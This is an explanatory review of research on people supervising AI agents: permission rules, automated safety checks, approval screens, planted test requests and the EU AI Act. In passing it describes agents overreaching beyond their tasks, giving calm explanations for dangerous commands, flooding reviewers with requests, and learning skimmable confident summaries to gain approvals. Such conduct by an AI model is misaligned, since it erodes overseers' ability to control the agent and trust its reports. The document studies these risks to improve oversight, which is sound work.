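Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c is then 0, and the volunteers with the organised screen were close to that. In ordinary use, answering the same way could do more harm than good. Suppose only 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, refusing a safe request loses 10 minutes, and approving an unsafe one loses 1,200. Per 1,000 requests, people who answered like these volunteers would lose about 1,500 minutes with the plain prompt and 1,700 with the organised screen. Approving everything unread would lose 1,200. People would probably become more lenient as danger became rarer, but we don't know by how much. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

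### Rules that say "ask"

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

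Some participants had to approve or refuse each action. Others saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked for review, which included all seven that went too far. The rest set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review first | Own rules |
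|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Excessive actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who used their own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

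The rules blocked little because most left the decision for later. Participants wrote 140 rules: 114 "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 excessive actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them, whereas the "allow" rules let through only 15.

Choosing "ask" can be sensible, because "never" would also have stopped some purchases and messages that the tasks required. But none of the tasks required the agent to read private information. Participants didn't know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for it. They then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages.

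It is not clear why people with rules approved more. Part of the reason may be that those who wrote "never" rules, who might have been the strictest, dropped out of the count of prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference, because more excessive actions went ahead in the rules group even counting the automatic blocks. Perhaps people with rules assumed that any request reaching them had already passed a test.

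The experiment also doesn't show that the approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, whether or not it did any harm. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call many travellers would welcome. Participants also had no money or privacy of their own at stake.

An "ask" rule is a way of waiting, because it puts off the decision until the user can see the particular request. It protects the user only if they look at the request carefully.

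### When an automated check chooses what to ask

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 agent products relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. By August, Anthropic had made an automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. The check never approves some actions, such as sending passwords outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode, where the check runs, or run the command by hand.

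A supervisor working with such a check sees few requests, but they are far more likely to be unsafe than the average action. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Suppose also that the check catches 89% of the unsafe actions, as Anthropic's did with the commands shown to its 1,053 testers, and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, a figure chosen for illustration.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
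|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person | 89 | 999 | 8.2% |
| Let through | 11 | 98,901 | 0.01% |

About 8% of flagged actions, or 1 in 12, are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of all actions. This share depends heavily on the check's false alarm rate. It would be about 17% with the rates from Anthropic's earlier test, which were 0.4% for false alarms and 83% for unauthorised actions caught. It would be under 2% if the check flagged 5% of safe actions.

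The approval threshold for deleting a folder of old files is still 99.2%, because it depends only on how much time each of the two mistakes wastes. But a typical flagged request is only 91.8% likely to be sound, compared with 99.9% for a typical request before the check. Approving a typical request without the check gains about 9 minutes on average, while approving a typical flagged one loses about 89. A supervisor should therefore want much stronger signs of safety before approving a flagged request. The table shows the best criterion, and the resulting approval rate, for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.77.

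| Cost of approving an unsafe action | All requests, 1 in 1,000 unsafe | Flagged requests, 1 in 12 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 minutes | c = +1.19, approves 98% | c = −1.34, approves 30% |
| 30 minutes | c = +3.27, approves nearly all | c = +0.74, approves 91% |

A reviewer who was right to approve 98% of requests last month might be right to approve only 30% after the company installs a check. A reviewer who kept approving at the old rate would undo most of the check's protection. These approval rates are probably a little high for flagged requests, because a safe action that sets off the check tends to look dangerous to a person too and is therefore harder to tell from an unsafe one.

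In Yan's experiment, the AI model flagged every excessive action for review, and people still approved 46% of them. The approval prompts described each action neutrally, and people might have rejected more of them if the screen had explained why the model flagged each one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, recommends putting the software's own warning before the agent's explanation, since an agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. Reviewers would also benefit from knowing how many flagged requests turn out to be unsafe.

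What gets flagged matters too, because each request uses some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also models an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests. If most are harmless, the share of unsafe requests falls, and approving becomes sensible again for a reviewer who doesn't know about the attack.

Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants. An automatic check could therefore block plainly dangerous actions and leave questions about the user's wishes to a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that could support this arrangement. It separates actions that break the user's instructions from those it can't check because some records are missing. In tests with two small AI models, blocking both kinds cut the runs in which an agent did something forbidden from 110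 out of 240 to 13, while the number of legitimate jobs finished fell only from 214 to 206. When the records were incomplete, though, the agents finished just 77% of legitimate jobs, so Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person and pointing out what is missing.

### A "wait" button

Waiting is also most useful for flagged requests. Suppose the owner of the old files can say for certain whether they matter. Waiting for her answer then gains an average of 9.2 minutes per flagged deletion, before subtracting the time lost to the delay. Refusing gains nothing and approving loses 89 minutes, so waiting is best if the delay loses less than 9.2 minutes. For an unscreened deletion, waiting is better than approving only if the delay loses less than 1.2 minutes.

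A prompt could offer waiting for an answer as a third button beside "approve" and "refuse". To decide whether to wait, the supervisor would need to know who will answer, how long that is likely to take and which parts of the job must stop in the meantime. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make the consequences of an action, and whether anyone can reverse it, clearer to the user. The prompt should show the downsides of waiting alongside this information.

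Nobody seems to have tested a "wait" button on people who supervise agents. Yan's participants chose the middle option for 81% of their rules, so supervisors might press "wait" too often, either to avoid a hard choice or because it looks cautious. A trial should include some requests where waiting is best and others where it wastes time.

The software must also keep a request open while the supervisor waits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that an approval request never be answered automatically while the program is running. If the user stops the agent, the software should withdraw the agent's open requests and tell it that nobody refused them, since it may otherwise assume that someone did. The guide describes a program that answered an open request with "cancel" while shutting down, which then counted as a refusal. It also describes a setting that lets people refuse requests from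 a locked phone but not approve them, which makes it harder to approve something in a hurry. The guide's rules have passed software tests, but those tests don't show how people respond to the rules.

### Undo buttons and countdowns

Supervisors have less reason to wait when mistakes are easy to undo. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents save checkpoints so that developers can reverse unwanted changes, including changes outside the code. Making mistakes easier to reverse justifies more approvals whether or not the supervisor has an action bias. In the table above, the best approval rate for flagged requests rises from 30% to 91% when the loss from an unsafe action falls from 1,200 minutes to 30. But people have to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept or checked records of what their agents did.

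For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would spare people many prompts, but it also makes proceeding the default, so action bias would lead to needless cancelling instead of needless approval. The user also learns nothing new during a countdown of a few seconds, unlike when waiting for the owner of the files.

Designers could instead lock the "approve" button for a few seconds to make people think. The volunteers who used the organised screen took twice as long as those with the plain prompt and approved fewer unsafe requests. But they also had more to read, so the result doesn't show that a pause alone would help.

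### Judging before the agent does

Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. They report no experiment. The coin-flip trial suggests this may have a limited effect, since analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But those analysts did not have to write their position down first, and doing so might have made them hold to it more firmly.

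Asking users for their judgement before they see the agent's proposal suits plans better than permission prompts, because a prompt reveals the agent's request as soon as it appears. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and its limits with the user before starting. A user who writes "summary totals only" at that point has made a judgement without seeing the proposal. The approval screen can later show those words beside the request, as Hossain and colleagues' log and organised screens did. Their experiment added the user's words and the agent's history together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

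Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving people several options, which could include waiting, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They warn that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company's users could switch off the approval screen that encourages the most careful review.

They also propose barring people from approving work they benefit from. This would address the approver's wish to get the job finished, which looks the same as action bias when the agent asks before acting. But a colleague with no stake in the job may know less about what the user wanted, and someone who has to answer for accidents but gains nothing from progress may refuse too often.

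### Planted requests

The planted errors mentioned earlier could include dangerous commands that the software will never run. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could get a break, a change of duties or more training. This could identify a tired reviewer before a real accident happens.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted dangers. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. But planting many also makes danger more common. If 1 real request in 1,000 is unsafe and the employer adds one planted danger for every 100 requests, she will see dangerous requests about 11 times as often. She will probably catch a larger share of them as a result, so her score may overstate how well she would do without the tests, although the extra vigilance is useful while they last.

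Mitchell and colleagues warn that these tests are a form of surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. A reviewer whose pay depended on catching planted dangers could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Planting safe requests as well would reduce that problem. If employers also planted requests where waiting is best and tested both defaults, they could measure action bias in ordinary work, which none of the other measures allows.

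Planted requests would also help companies decide how much freedom to give an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If a company judges reliability by how often people approve requests, an agent with an inattentive supervisor will get more freedom. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar danger in training, where agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim if developers treat approvals as a sign of success.

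### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act currently requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to understand its limits and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. This matters for agents because stopping one halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish.

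Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not mention action bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with no legal force, also discusses automation bias and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

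Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the requirement for applying to the company that provides the system, when automation bias also depends on workload and training, which the organisation using the system controls. They add that providers might only display a warning, and that it would be hard to prove in court that an overseer was biased, because the right decision is often unknown. A rule about action bias would raise the same problem of proof.

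They also warn that measures against automation bias could make people reject sound output too often. Warning supervisors about automation bias could therefore counteract action bias when an agent asks before acting, but cause more needless interruptions when the agent acts unless stopped.

Article 14 doesn't require a "wait" option or specify what should happen if the overseer does nothing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen shown only before work begins would not be enough, because overseers must be able to intervene while the system is running. This is one interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. The paper recommends letting agents read low-risk information freely but having them ask the owner again before payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

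The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the compliance date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed them, cites delays in preparing technical standards as part of the difficulty. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

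Even then, the rules will leave out many agents. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that helps a university choose its students could count as high-risk, but one that tidies a home computer probably would not.

The standards for high-risk systems are unfinished, so they could still include more precise requirements. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, which covers quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could, for instance, require providers to report how often overseers stop sound actions as well as how often they approve unsafe ones.
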